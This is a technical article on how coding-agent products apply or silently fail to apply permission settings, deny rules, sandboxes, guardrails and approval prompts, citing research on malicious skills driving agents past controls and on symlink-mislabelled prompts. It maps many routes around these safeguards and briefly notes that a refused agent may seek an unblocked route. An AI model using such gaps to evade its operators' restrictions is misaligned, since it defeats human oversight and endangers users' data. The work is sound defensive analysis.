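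Setting `alwaysThinkingEnabled` to `false` in Claude Code should turn off extended thinking, the reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Anthropic states that this has no effect on models that always think, such as Opus 5.5. With a third-party provider, Claude Code omits the thinking parameter from the request instead of sending an instruction to turn thinking off, so some models may still think. Kimi's `max_output_size` caps the length of a model's output, but only for `anthropic`, one of the seven provider types that an operator can configure. The other six accept the setting but ignore it.

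Settings like these mostly affect cost and speed, though a cap on output also limits spending. A harness can enforce such a limit more reliably by applying it before sending the request. Claude Code does this with `maxEffortLevel`, which caps the reasoning effort a session can request. Because Claude Code lowers the value itself, the cap holds whichever provider receives the request.

In 2025, two popular gateways had opposite defaults for handling parameters that the chosen model didn't support. OpenRouter ignored the unsupported parameter and sent the rest of the request. Its `require_parameters` option restricted the request to providers that supported every parameter, so the request failed if there were none. LiteLLM raised an error unless the operator set `drop_params`, which discarded unsupported parameters. These defaults can change, so an operator who switches gateways should check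 the current behaviour before relying on any parameter as a limit.

### What earlier research found

Researchers described faults of this kind in server software long before coding agents existed. *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) argued that developers were too quick to blame users for configuration errors. It introduced SPEX, a tool that analyses source code to trace each setting from where the program reads it to where it is used, and infers constraints on the setting, such as a permitted range or a dependence on another setting. SPEX then tests how the program reacts to settings that break these constraints.

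SPEX inferred about 3,800 constraints on more than 2,500 settings in a commercial storage system and six open-source servers. It also exposed 743 cases in which a program reacted badly to a mistaken setting, for example by crashing or failing without an explanation. Developers had confirmed or fixed 364 of these cases by publication.

Two of the paper's categories concern silent failures. In a "silent violation", the program replaces the user's value without reporting the change. In "silent ignorance", it ignores the value, usually because the setting takes effect only when another setting has a particular value. Cursor's allowlist is an example of silent ignorance, since it worked only when the legacy terminal option was on. Kimi's deny rules are a more extreme case, because Kimi had no code to load them at startup.

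Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, studied settings that a program doesn't need until something goes wrong, such as those that control recovery from a crash. An error in one of these can stay hidden for months and then break the recovery. In the systems they examined, between 14.0 and 93.2 per cent of such settings had no dedicated check at startup. Their tool, PCheck, generates startup checks that imitate the code that later uses the setting, and it detected more than 75 per cent of the real errors they tested it on.

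A deny rule is similar, since an agent can work for weeks before it attempts the forbidden action. An early check like PCheck's would catch many malformed rules. It probably wouldn't have caught Kimi's fault, because PCheck imitates the code that uses a setting, and no code in Kimi passed the rules from the file to the point of use. Tracing a setting through the source code, as SPEX does, is more promising here, because it would have shown that the rules went no further than the parser.

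It isn't known how often settings in agent frameworks have no effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. They found that the harness contributed to the problem in 218 reports, and that in 147 of these a guardrail such as a command filter or a sandbox had failed. But their categories don't include settings that never took effect, so any incident that such a setting contributed to would have been classified under another category.

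The collection method would also miss many such faults. Most of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm (158) or a demonstrated attack (49), and the other 83 describe weaknesses that hadn't yet caused damage. Nobody has a reason to report an inert rule if no agent has ever acted against it. The cases from Claude Code, Kimi and Cursor show that these faults occur in widely used products, but they can't be used to estimate how common the faults are.

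### What schemas and startup warnings catch

A strict schema rejects a settings file that contains an unknown key or a value of the wrong type, whereas a tolerant one skips whatever it doesn't recognise. Tolerance lets a team share one file across different versions, because older versions still start when the file contains a new option. Skipping a restriction is more serious, since that entry may have been meant to keep the agent out of customer records. A harness can reasonably skip an invalid colour theme but reject a file with an invalid deny rule.

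Startup warnings can use facts that a schema usually leaves out, such as which tools exist. According to Anthropic, Claude Code warns about a deny or ask rule whose tool name matches no known tool. But this check skips every name that contains an underscore, and all MCP tool names contain several. If Ines misspells the name of her database server's update tool in a deny rule, she gets no warning and the tool stays available. The exemption probably exists because Claude Code can't know which tools a server offers until it connects.

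The table shows what each kind of check could do about the faults in this section if developers built it well. Current versions may not do all of this.

| Inert setting | Could a schema reject it? | Could a startup warning flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in `.claudeignore` | No, the harness never parses the file | Yes, if the harness looks for a file with that name |
| A step limit under its old name | Yes, if it rejects unknown keys | Yes, and Kimi does this |
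| `Grep(secrets/**)` | Yes, if it specifies which tools accept a path | Yes |
| A misspelt MCP tool name | No, the server supplies the names | Only after the server has listed its tools |
| A full path with one slash too few | No, the pattern is valid | Yes, if it reports patterns that match no existing file |
| Cursor's allowlist in sandbox mode | Only if it compares settings with one another | Yes, or the screen could grey out the field |
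| An output cap that the provider type doesn't read | Only if it compares the cap with the provider type | Yes |
| Kimi's deny rules | No, they were valid | Not by examining the file |

Kimi's deny rules had valid keys and named real tools, so neither a schema nor a warning based on the file's contents would have caught the fault. The developers' tests could have missed it too, because the missing step was the one that should have sent the rules from the parser to the checker. A test of the parser alone would have passed, and so could a test that gave rules directly to the checker.

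A program can detect this fault only by examining the checker after startup, either by reading the rules it holds or by sending it a call that the rules forbid. An operator looking at a list of active rules also needs to know where the program gets that list. In Kimi, a list built from the parsed file would have shown all the deny rules, while one read from the checker's memory would have been empty.

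## Settings overridden by another source, mode or component

A rule that reaches the checker can still be overridden. Another file may give the same setting a different value, the session may run in a mode that skips the check, or one part of the program may use its own value. Most of these overrides are intentional features, so there is no reason for the harness to report an error.

### Two ways to combine sources

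A harness may take settings from its built-in defaults, the user's file, files in the project, the command line and an administrator. When these settings conflict, it needs a rule for choosing between them. Under "the last source wins", it reads the sources from the lowest rank to the highest, and each value replaces any earlier value for the same setting. Under "any denial wins", it collects the denials from every source, and a single denial blocks the action even if another source allows it.

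Suppose Ines hires a freelancer, Tomás, who adds a shared settings file to the project. A hypothetical harness reads Ines's user file first, then the shared file, then her personal settings file for the project.

| Setting | Ines's user file | Tomás's shared file | Ines's personal project file | Last source wins | Any denial wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of replies | English | Spanish | English | English | No answer |
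| Read `secrets` | deny | allow | not set | allow | deny |
| Push code to the live shop | not set | deny | allow | allow | deny |

If the last source takes precedence, Tomás's file cancels Ines's rule about `secrets`. He may have had a good reason, such as a backup script that needed the folder, but Ines gets no message. If any denial takes precedence, her rule stays in effect. The last row shows the drawback, which is that Ines can't exempt herself from Tomás's rule without editing the shared file.

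The denial scheme doesn't determine which language to use, because neither English nor Spanish is stricter. It would also work badly for an on/off preference, such as whether to show tips, because if "off" counted as a denial, one person could turn tips off for everyone.

For restrictions, the denial scheme is also easier to check. The harness blocks every action that any of the three files denies, so their order doesn't matter, and adding a file can't unblock anything. Once Ines finds a loaded file that denies reading `secrets`, she doesn't need to read the others. Under the other scheme, she would have to check every higher-ranked source, and check again whenever someone added one.

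Merging lists protects an operator only if the lists contain denials. An allowlist blocks everything that isn't on it, so the strict way to combine two allowlists is to keep only the entries they share. Claude Code instead keeps every entry from both. If Ines's user file lets sandboxed commands reach only `github.com` and the project's file lists only `example.com`, the commands can reach both domains.

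### How three products combine them

Claude Code uses both schemes. The highest-ranked source sets most single values, but for permissions, any deny rule overrides allow rules, even more specific ones. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for all `aws` commands blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that command.

However, some of Claude Code's restrictions are single values that a project can override. One is `disableAllHooks`, which turns off hooks, the commands that the harness runs at fixed points in a session. A repository can supply its own hooks. If a user sets `disableAllHooks` to `true` in their user file and then starts a scripted run on someone else's repository, the repository's settings can change it back to `false`, because project settings outrank user settings. Anthropic recommends passing the setting on the command line instead, where it outranks the project's settings.

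Other keys follow different rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies `true` for `disableClaudeAiConnectors` if any file sets it. When several files set `maxEffortLevel`, Claude Code applies the lowest cap. Operators can't tell from a key's name which rule it follows, so they have to look up each key in the reference.

A cloud session also ignores any deny rule that Ines keeps in her user file or personal project file, because it doesn't read either file.

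A mod can override even a deny rule. Mods are plugins that include JavaScript functions, which Anthropic says Claude Code calls within its own process. Some mods review tool calls and can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. By default, they can't do this if the machine has managed settings or the user has logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan, though the organisation can change that. A session that runs on an API key doesn't count as logged in, even if the machine has stored a Team or Enterprise login. So if Ines works alone on a personal plan, her rule about `secrets` holds only as long as no mod she has installed approves the read.

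An organisation can deliver managed settings through several sources, which can conflict. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* ranks settings from its web console first, then device-management policies, then files on the machine. By default Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others.

Suppose one administrator puts a deny rule in a file on every laptop, and a colleague later uses the console to change how long Claude Code keeps old sessions. The console now supplies the policy, so the unrelated deny rule stops applying, and Claude Code shows no warning. Since version 2.1.242, `/status` lists the skipped sources, and administrators can choose to merge the sources instead. Merging combines the lists and applies the strictest value of each lock (a setting that stops lower levels from loosening a policy).

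One of these locks, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, can remove restrictions because it makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from user and project files. Anthropic's description makes no exception for deny rules, so a developer's stricter rule would be ignored too. Administrators can keep the deny rules their teams depend on by copying them into the managed policy before turning the lock on.

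In OpenAI's Codex, a permission profile is a named set of file and network rules for the commands that Codex runs. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, when two rules conflict, the one for the more specific path applies, and a denial takes precedence only when both rules are for the same path. For example, a profile can deny `~/Documents` and still let commands write to `~/Documents/codex`. Ines therefore couldn't rely on a deny entry for `secrets` without checking for entries about its subfolders. A higher-ranked configuration file can also replace her entry within the same profile.

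If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, perhaps left over from a forgotten setup, Codex uses the older sandbox settings and ignores the permission profile, including its denials. The exception is when administrators list permitted profiles under `allowed_permission_profiles` in `requirements.toml`. Codex then uses profiles and refuses any that aren't on the list. OpenAI labels profiles as beta, so these rules may change.

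Cortex Code, the data company Snowflake's coding agent, ranks project settings above user settings. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes an experimental sandbox that is off by default. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules, but a single setting turns the sandbox on or off. Under the documented ranking, a project file that sets it to `false` would override a user's `true`. The guide doesn't specify whether a project's deny list adds to the user's list or replaces it, so an operator with both would need to test the combination. Administrators can enforce a sandbox policy through a managed file.

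| | Claude Code | Codex profiles | Cortex Code sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad denial against a narrower permission | The denial wins | The narrower path wins | The denial wins |
| Same single value in user and project files | Usually the project's | The higher-ranked file's | The project's |
| Administrator's control | Managed settings | `requirements.toml` | Managed settings file |
| One way to lose a restriction | A mod approves the call | An old `sandbox_mode` line | A project file turns the sandbox off |

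### Modes that skip the question

A permission mode determines what the harness does with calls that no deny or ask rule covers. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code runs them without asking. For its Agent SDK, a library for building agents, Anthropic gives the order of checks as hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules and an approval function that the operator can write. Deny rules therefore still work in bypass mode, but the mode approves every remaining call before allow rules or the approval function can check it.

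This can surprise an operator who relies on one of those later checks to restrict the agent. Anthropic warns that allowing only `Read` doesn't limit a session in bypass mode, because the harness also approves shell commands and edits. The operator's approval function never runs either, though the TypeScript version of the library warns once about this. To block particular tools in this mode, the operator must list them as disallowed.

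Bypass mode is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in it and that 62 per cent of users have either used it or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. An administrator who relies on approval prompts should probably assume that some colleagues don't see them. Any settings file can disable bypass mode, but that choice is safe from being overridden only in managed settings.

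The starting mode has its own precedence rules. Claude Code uses the command-line flag if there is one, then `defaultMode` from a settings file, then the built-in default. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file, including one in a downloaded project, could start a session in bypass mode. Project settings files can no longer do this, and they can't select auto mode either.

Anthropic notes that when a project file selects auto mode, Claude Code falls back to the built-in default instead of the user's own `defaultMode`. Suppose Ines's user file selects Manual mode and Tomás's project file selects auto. Claude Code rejects his value without restoring hers. If auto mode is the built-in default on her plan, her session should still start in auto mode.

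Turning on a sandbox can also remove prompts. If Ines has an ask rule for all shell commands and then enables Claude Code's sandbox, sandboxed commands run without asking her by default. Claude Code still applies narrower ask rules, such as one for `git push`, so Ines can write a separate rule for each command she wants to approve herself. Cursor's sandbox mode similarly replaced its command allowlist.

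### Approvals that widen a limit

In Cursor, a project's `sandbox.json` file can restrict network access for sandboxed commands. One user set it to deny all connections and found that the agent could still request network access, which the user could then grant. In *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, the user reports finding no official way to disable these requests and asks for a strict mode that disables them.

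The restriction is in force only if the user meant "no network without my approval". The file still blocks a command that tries to connect when the agent hasn't asked for access, but one click can lift the block. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, so operators who want to rule out network access can't rely on an approval prompt.

Cortex Code has a similar fallback, but the operator can turn it off. By default, when a command can't run in the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it directly on the machine. If the operator sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, the command fails unless it is on a list of commands that always run outside the sandbox. This is close to the strict mode the Cursor user wanted.

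### Cursor's worktree setup

Sometimes no setting can change the outcome because part of the program uses a fixed value. Cursor's command-line agent can work in a Git worktree, an extra working copy of a project, so that its edits don't affect the developer's own copy. A new worktree lacks the files a build produces, so the agent first runs a setup step defined in the repository.

Manifold Security found that this step always ran outside the sandbox, even when the user passed the flag that enables it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, a fixed policy in this code path disabled the sandbox regardless of the flag. The step also ran before Cursor asked whether the user trusted the repository.

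Manifold reported both problems on 20 July 2026. Three days later Cursor released a build that waits for the user's answer about trust before running the setup. It then closed the report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact, and published no advisory. Manifold says Cursor's reasons were that a user would have to clone or open an attacker's repository and that the report hadn't demonstrated a bypass of the trust check. Manifold answered that cloning repositories is what the product is for.

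Cursor's reasons, as Manifold relays them, don't address the sandbox. A developer can trust a repository enough to work on it and still want to confine its scripts, since even a well-meant script can delete the wrong folder. When Manifold published its findings on 10 August, it said current builds still ran the setup outside the sandbox. The magazine's article contains no comment from Cursor. Developers who need the sandbox can skip the setup step with a documented flag.

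Cursor's editor handles worktrees differently from its command-line agent. A reply in *New /worktree waits for approval due to sandbox*, a thread about version 3.1.17, explains that the editor's `/worktree` command works through the agent's shell and so needs the usual sandbox approval. An operator who saw the sandbox hold a command in the editor would have been wrong to expect the same from the command-line agent.

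### Defaults that change with an update

An operator who never set an option depends on its default, which the vendor can change. Before version 3.0, Cursor's editor created worktrees without prompts. In the forum request */worktree and /apply-worktree should not require sandbox permission approvals*, a user complained that the replacement commands need two or three approvals each time. In *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, another user found that setup commands which used to run automatically now waited for approval. These users noticed the change at once because the approval prompts interrupted them.

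Claude Code switched its default to auto mode on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. If Ines never chose a mode and expected the agent to ask before each command, it would now ask far less often, even though her files haven't changed. Setting `defaultMode` in her own file would protect her from another change to the default, as long as no project file overrides it.

Auto mode also makes some sessions stricter. Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one for every Python command, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

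New releases can also widen what an old setting allows. Claude Code's `availableModels` restricts which models people can select, but Anthropic explains that an entry for `claude-opus-5` also permits later versions such as Opus 5.5. An administrator who meant to approve only Opus 5 would have approved its successor without knowing it. Since version 2.1.283, administrators can require exact matches. Codex's managed list of profiles blocks any profile that a future version adds until an administrator lists it. Restrictions that rely on defaults or open-ended lists need retesting after each update.

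### Who should have the last word

The argument for giving project settings priority is that they travel with the code, so everyone who works on the shop gets the same restrictions, and that the people who maintain the project know which folders are dangerous. But a project can also come from a stranger. Claude Code therefore applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately but, in interactive sessions, holds its allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder. Cortex Code users have to trust the project more, because a project file can override their settings to make restrictions either tighter or looser.

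Users can tell when a restriction is blocking legitimate work, but they are also the people most likely to approve something in a hurry. The Cursor user who asked for a strict mode wanted to make the decision once, in a file, and not have to make it again during a task. That seems reasonable, and a product can offer it without taking authority away from users.

Administrators are responsible for the customer data, and their settings stay in force even if a malicious web page misleads both the agent and the user. But administrators can't foresee every task, and users may turn off a restriction entirely if it doesn't suit their work. When Cursor's sandbox asked one user for permission to write to every file in a worktree, a reply in *Cursor 2.0 Agent in Git Worktree asks to write to every file* suggested trying "Run Everything", a mode with no restrictions. One forum thread doesn't show how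 often people take such advice. Managed settings also don't apply to other tools, and a developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit them.

Separating the right to add a restriction from the right to lift one would settle much of this dispute. All three parties can safely add restrictions, because the worst result is blocked work, which people notice and fix. Only whoever set a restriction, or someone with authority over them, should be able to lift it. Claude Code follows this principle for exceptions inside deny lists, where an exception in one source can't cancel a denial from another, but not for `disableAllHooks`, where the project can undo the user's choice.

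Ines administers her own machine, so she can put the rule about `secrets` in a managed settings file. By default, a mod then couldn't approve a call that the rule blocks. She could still remove the rule, but she would have to edit the file, which is harder to do by accident than clicking "yes".

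## Restrictions that cover less than their names suggest

Suppose Ines has put her rule about `secrets` in a managed settings file, so no project file or mod can override it. The agent may still be able to read the folder, because Claude Code checks only some kinds of reads against the rule.

A restriction can cover less than its name suggests in three ways. The agent may take a route where no check runs, as when a test suite opens a file. The check may run but apply a rule that omits the action, as when a rule against deleting records doesn't cover overwriting them. Or the check may finish only after the action has happened.

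How much a gap matters depends on how often the agent uses the route that the restriction leaves open. Suppose that in a year, without any restriction, Ines's agent would read `secrets` 60 times with the file-reading tool, 25 times with shell commands that name a file, and 15 times through the test suite. A rule that covers everything except the test suite would stop 85 of those 100 reads, which is useful against accidents. But it could stop none if a hostile instruction makes the agent use the test suite every time. Even without a hostile instruction, an agent that is refused may try other routes and find the open one.

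### Rules that match the text of a command

To keep the agent from publishing code, Ines might write the deny rule `Bash(git push *)`, which blocks commands that begin with `git push`. Before comparing a command with the rule, Claude Code splits combined commands into parts, looks inside loops and nested commands, and strips a fixed list of wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit. The rule therefore catches many ordinary variations, but Anthropic says it covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

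A command names a program and its arguments, but what the program does also depends on scripts, variables, configuration files and network responses. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` file lists under that name, so editing that entry changes what `npm test` does without changing the command's text. A download command that names a permitted site can download from a different site if the permitted one redirects it.

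A more thorough checker could read the scripts too, but Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do a particular thing, such as open a certain file. A checker can still be safe if it holds everything it can't analyse, though it will then also hold some harmless commands. Claude Code does something like this in Manual mode, where it asks the user about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

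As with a missing rule, an allow rule that fails to match usually just means an approval prompt for Ines, but a deny rule that fails to match may let the command run. Text matching therefore works better for listing a few permitted commands than for listing all the forbidden ones.

This advantage disappears if the allow rules are broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line program had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5 per cent allow every command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect because an interpreter runs any program it is given. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

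### What the names of settings leave out

Several other settings in Claude Code sound broader than they are, according to Anthropic's documentation.

| Setting | What an operator might expect | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Deny `Read(./secrets/**)` | Nothing can read the folder | Built-in file tools, and recognised shell commands that name a file in the folder |
| Deny `WebFetch` | The agent has no web access | The page-fetching tool, but not shell commands that use the network |
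| Deny `Cd(./secrets)` | The agent can't enter the folder | Only the `/cd` command, which the user types |
| Deny `Agent(model:opus)` | No subagent runs on Opus | Calls that use the short name `opus`, but not the full model name or calls that specify no model |
| Manual mode | Every command needs approval | Commands outside a built-in read-only list, which includes `cat` and `grep` |

Claude Code has applied the read rule to files that a command takes as redirected input since version 2.1.257, and to image paths that users paste into a prompt since version 2.1.290, so the same rule protects less in older versions. A `Read` denial also stops the ordinary editing tools from changing a file, but not the tool that edits notebooks, so Anthropic recommends adding an `Edit` rule for files that no tool may change.

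Anthropic recommends the sandbox for the programs that a path rule misses. But *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a paper from the security company NCC Group that examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, found that the sandbox typically applies to the shell tool but may not apply to the agent's other tools. Ines therefore needs the path rule for Claude Code's own file tools and the sandbox for shell commands. Neither covers an MCP server that can read her disk, so she would have to deny that server's tools by name.

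### Lists of allowed tools

In Claude Code, the list of "allowed tools" specifies what can run without approval, although its name suggests that it excludes everything else. One reason for this design is the "don't ask again" option, which adds an entry to the list. If the list were exhaustive, a user who chose that option for the first time, for `npm test`, would disable every other command.

The permission mode determines what happens to a shell command that isn't on the list. The table covers cases where no deny or ask rule applies and the command isn't on the built-in read-only list.

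| Permission mode | Effect on an unlisted command |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Auto | The classifier decides |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses it |
| `bypassPermissions` | Claude Code runs it |

The list restricts tools only in `dontAsk` mode. In the other modes, Ines has to deny a tool by name to remove it.

The same declaration can also have different effects in different products. A skill, an installable package of instructions and code, can declare a list of allowed tools. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen Code, a coding agent, turns this list into rules for automatic approval, whereas another agent, Pochi, treats it as a restriction. Because the skill's author writes the list, a stranger's skill can make Qwen Code ask for approval less often.

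### Permission for a tool and for a particular call

Even a list that removes tools doesn't limit how the agent uses the remaining ones. A customer-service agent with a refund tool can use it to return €20 to a buyer or to send €2,000 to the wrong account.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that the policy doesn't permit. Stripe's toolkit lets the developer limit the agent to certain actions and restrict its access key, but the public code forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The audit couldn't determine whether Stripe's servers make further checks.

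These findings concern defaults, and developers can add their own checks. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, also offers a tool for this, ScopeGate, which compares each call with the operator's lists of permitted values and a maximum amount. Zuvic therefore has some interest in showing that such a tool is needed.

An early prototype of ScopeGate let through NaN ("not a number"), the value software uses for the result of an invalid calculation. A rule that refuses amounts greater than €100 doesn't refuse NaN, because NaN isn't greater than anything. The corrected version permits an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the maximum.

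### How much the strictest settings stopped

Wang and colleagues, whose work on Kimi's deny rules was discussed earlier, provide the best measurement of coverage across several products. With approvals switched off, they found 104 harmful flows in 11 open-source agents. In each flow, text from a malicious skill reached an operation such as running a command or reading a file, and caused observable harm. Three of the agents had no approval settings to test in the mode the researchers used. The researchers repeated the other eight agents' 89 flows under the strictest settings that worked without a person present, and 31 (34.8 per cent) succeeded again.

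| Agent | Restriction in the repeat | Flows that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Always ask, with an empty command allowlist | 22 of 24 |
| OpenCode | Ask before shell commands and edits | 0 of 17 |
| Hermes Agent | A deny rule of `*` | 1 of 16 |
| Kimi Code CLI | Deny rules for Bash, Write and Edit | 6 of 12 |
| Qwen Code | Default approval mode | 1 of 8 |
| Cline | Automatic approval off | 0 of 7 |
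| Pi Coding Agent | An extension blocking Bash, Write and Edit | 1 of 3 |
| Mistral Vibe | Automatic approval off | 0 of 2 |

The paper attributes nine of the 31 to enforcement failures, in which the policy covered the action but the program never applied it. Six occurred in Kimi, whose rules never loaded. The other three occurred in OpenClaw, which checked its approval settings on two of its routes for running commands but not on the default local route.

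The other 22 are policy-scope gaps, in which the control worked as designed but didn't cover the operation. OpenClaw accounts for 19 of these because its "always ask" setting applied to commands but not to the tools that read and write files. A separate option could confine those tools to the agent's workspace, but it was off by default. Pi's extension didn't block reading. In Hermes Agent and Qwen Code, an internal component started another process outside the approval check. Hermes Agent's `*` didn't cover a process that the file-search tool started, although the setting looks like a ban on everything.

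Reading was the worst-protected action, with 14 of 20 file-disclosure flows succeeding again. Approval systems often let an agent read files freely because reading changes nothing, but those files can contain passwords.

The 34.8 per cent figure reflects OpenClaw more than agents in general. Excluding OpenClaw, the result is 9 of 65, or about 14 per cent, and excluding Kimi as well, it is 3 of 53. The flows also aren't independent. If OpenClaw's approval setting had covered the file tools and so stopped 19 flows, the overall result would have fallen from 31 to 12 of 89.

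Of the 58 flows that didn't succeed again, 40 left explicit evidence that the control had blocked them. The other 18 didn't recur, but left no such evidence. If all 18 had succeeded on another try, the total succeeding again would have been 49 of 89, or 55 per cent.

The study is a preprint and used only one model, deepseek-v4-flash. The researchers chose these flows because they had worked before, so the results don't show how likely an arbitrary forbidden action is to get through. They also adapted Pi's extension from an official example, and another version might have blocked reading. The results don't show how well approval works with a person present, because every approval request was rejected or left waiting.

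The zeros for OpenCode, Cline and Mistral Vibe are encouraging, though Mistral Vibe had only two flows to repeat. Based on the study, "always ask" in OpenClaw needs a separate test for each kind of tool.

### Checks that finish after the action

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, a guardrail is a function that checks a user's request or an agent's answer and can stop the run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guardrail on the user's request starts at the same time as the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may have used tools before the guardrail stops the run.

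Suppose Ines's customer-service agent has a guardrail that takes two seconds to check for signs of fraud. The model asks for a refund after one second, and the harness issues the refund immediately. A second later, the guardrail detects the fraud and stops the run. The log shows that the guardrail worked, but the refund has already gone out. If Ines sets `runInParallel` to `false`, the guardrail finishes before the model starts.

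A guardrail on the final answer can only withhold that answer. It can't prevent a refund, because the agent has already used its tools by the time the guardrail runs.

These guardrails also have gaps when several agents share a job. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that request guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and answer guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. If one agent sorts messages, another issues refunds and a third writes the reply, neither kind would run on the refund agent. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect. The SDK has tool guardrails for this, which can reject a call before the tool runs. They work on functions the developer defines, but not on the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer or applying patches to files. The developer can also mark a tool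 as needing approval, which pauses the run before the tool executes.

Spending limits can have a milder version of this problem. If a harness checks the total only between steps, a session that has spent €9.90 of a €10 limit can start a step that costs €1.50 and end at €11.40. The total can exceed the limit by almost the cost of one step, or by the cost of several if subagents start steps at the same time. A limit on the number of steps has a further weakness, because one step can contain several tool calls, any of which can start a program that runs for hours.

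These overshoots are usually tolerable, and Ines can allow for them by setting a lower limit. A late check on an edit may be more serious. According to The Hacker News, researchers at the security company Wiz found that Windsurf, a code editor with an agent, wrote a file to disk before it showed its Accept and Reject buttons. Rejecting the edit could only undo it, so any program that read the file in the meantime would have used the new version.

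### Prompts that name the wrong file

An approval prompt can also appear in time but misdescribe the action. Wiz tested six coding assistants on projects in which a harmless-looking file was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Some asked for permission to edit the harmless-looking file and then changed the sensitive one. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning had identified the real target, but the prompt didn't show it.

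When Wiz published its findings on 8 July 2026, Amazon Q Developer, Cursor and Google Antigravity had fixes. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, because the user had chosen to trust the folder and had approved the edit. It also said it had added a warning about links in February, before Wiz's report.

Approving a change to one file isn't consent to changing another, though Anthropic is right that the user made both choices. Claude Code's current safeguards, according to Anthropic's documentation, are stricter than the company's reply to Wiz might suggest. The editing tools now refuse to write to a path that is itself a link. If a folder along the path is a link and the write would land outside the project, any prompt shows the real destination. When a tool opens an approved file, Claude Code also checks that the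 path still leads to the same place, in case the destination has changed since the approval.

### People who approve nearly everything

A permission prompt that arrives in time and describes the action correctly still depends on the person reading it. Anthropic tested this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the text of the prompt had changed.

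The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same set (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Tester approved | Tester stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

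Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than Ines would be with her shop. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment, even though a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

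These objections make the exact gap uncertain, but even if they are right, the approval prompt is not a strong safeguard. If Ines were four times as careful as the testers, she would still miss nearly half of the dangerous commands. Harmless requests could explain the high approval rates in ordinary use, but not the fall to 5 per cent in long sessions, where the planted commands were dangerous.

The 89 per cent figure also covers only commands the classifier reviewed. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's intention was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found that auto mode missed significantly more than the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported for real use, particularly because some file edits never went through the classifier. For example, a classifier that reviewed only 70 per cent of harmful actions and caught 89 per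 cent of those would stop about 62 per cent of the total.

In auto mode, Claude Code falls back to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. By Anthropic's figures, the user is a weaker reviewer than the classifier, so this fallback weakens review just after the classifier has repeatedly flagged the agent's actions as dangerous. A user who has seen few prompts that day may do better than the testers, but the experiment didn't test this.

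Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, but they also appear less often and give the user more to judge. Ines could reserve prompts for a few actions she would want to think about, such as publishing code to the live shop, and use enforced settings to block actions she never wants to permit.

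## What happens when the protection cannot start

Ines's path rules don't cover files that her test suite opens, so she depends on the sandbox for those. A harness needs the operating system to provide a sandbox, which it can't always do. When it can't, the harness either runs without the protection, which is called failing open, or refuses to run, which is called failing closed.

### What a sandbox needs from the machine

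On Linux, agent sandboxes usually rely on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the machine's files, users or network. Claude Code creates them with a helper program called bubblewrap and uses another, socat, to pass network traffic to a proxy that checks each destination. Someone has to install both. macOS has a built-in framework, Seatbelt, that does a similar job. Windows offered nothing comparable, according to OpenAI's account of building a Windows sandbox for Codex.

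Installing the helpers may not be enough, because the kernel must also let them create namespaces. The table shows what Anthropic says happens to Claude Code's sandbox when different machines use the same settings file.

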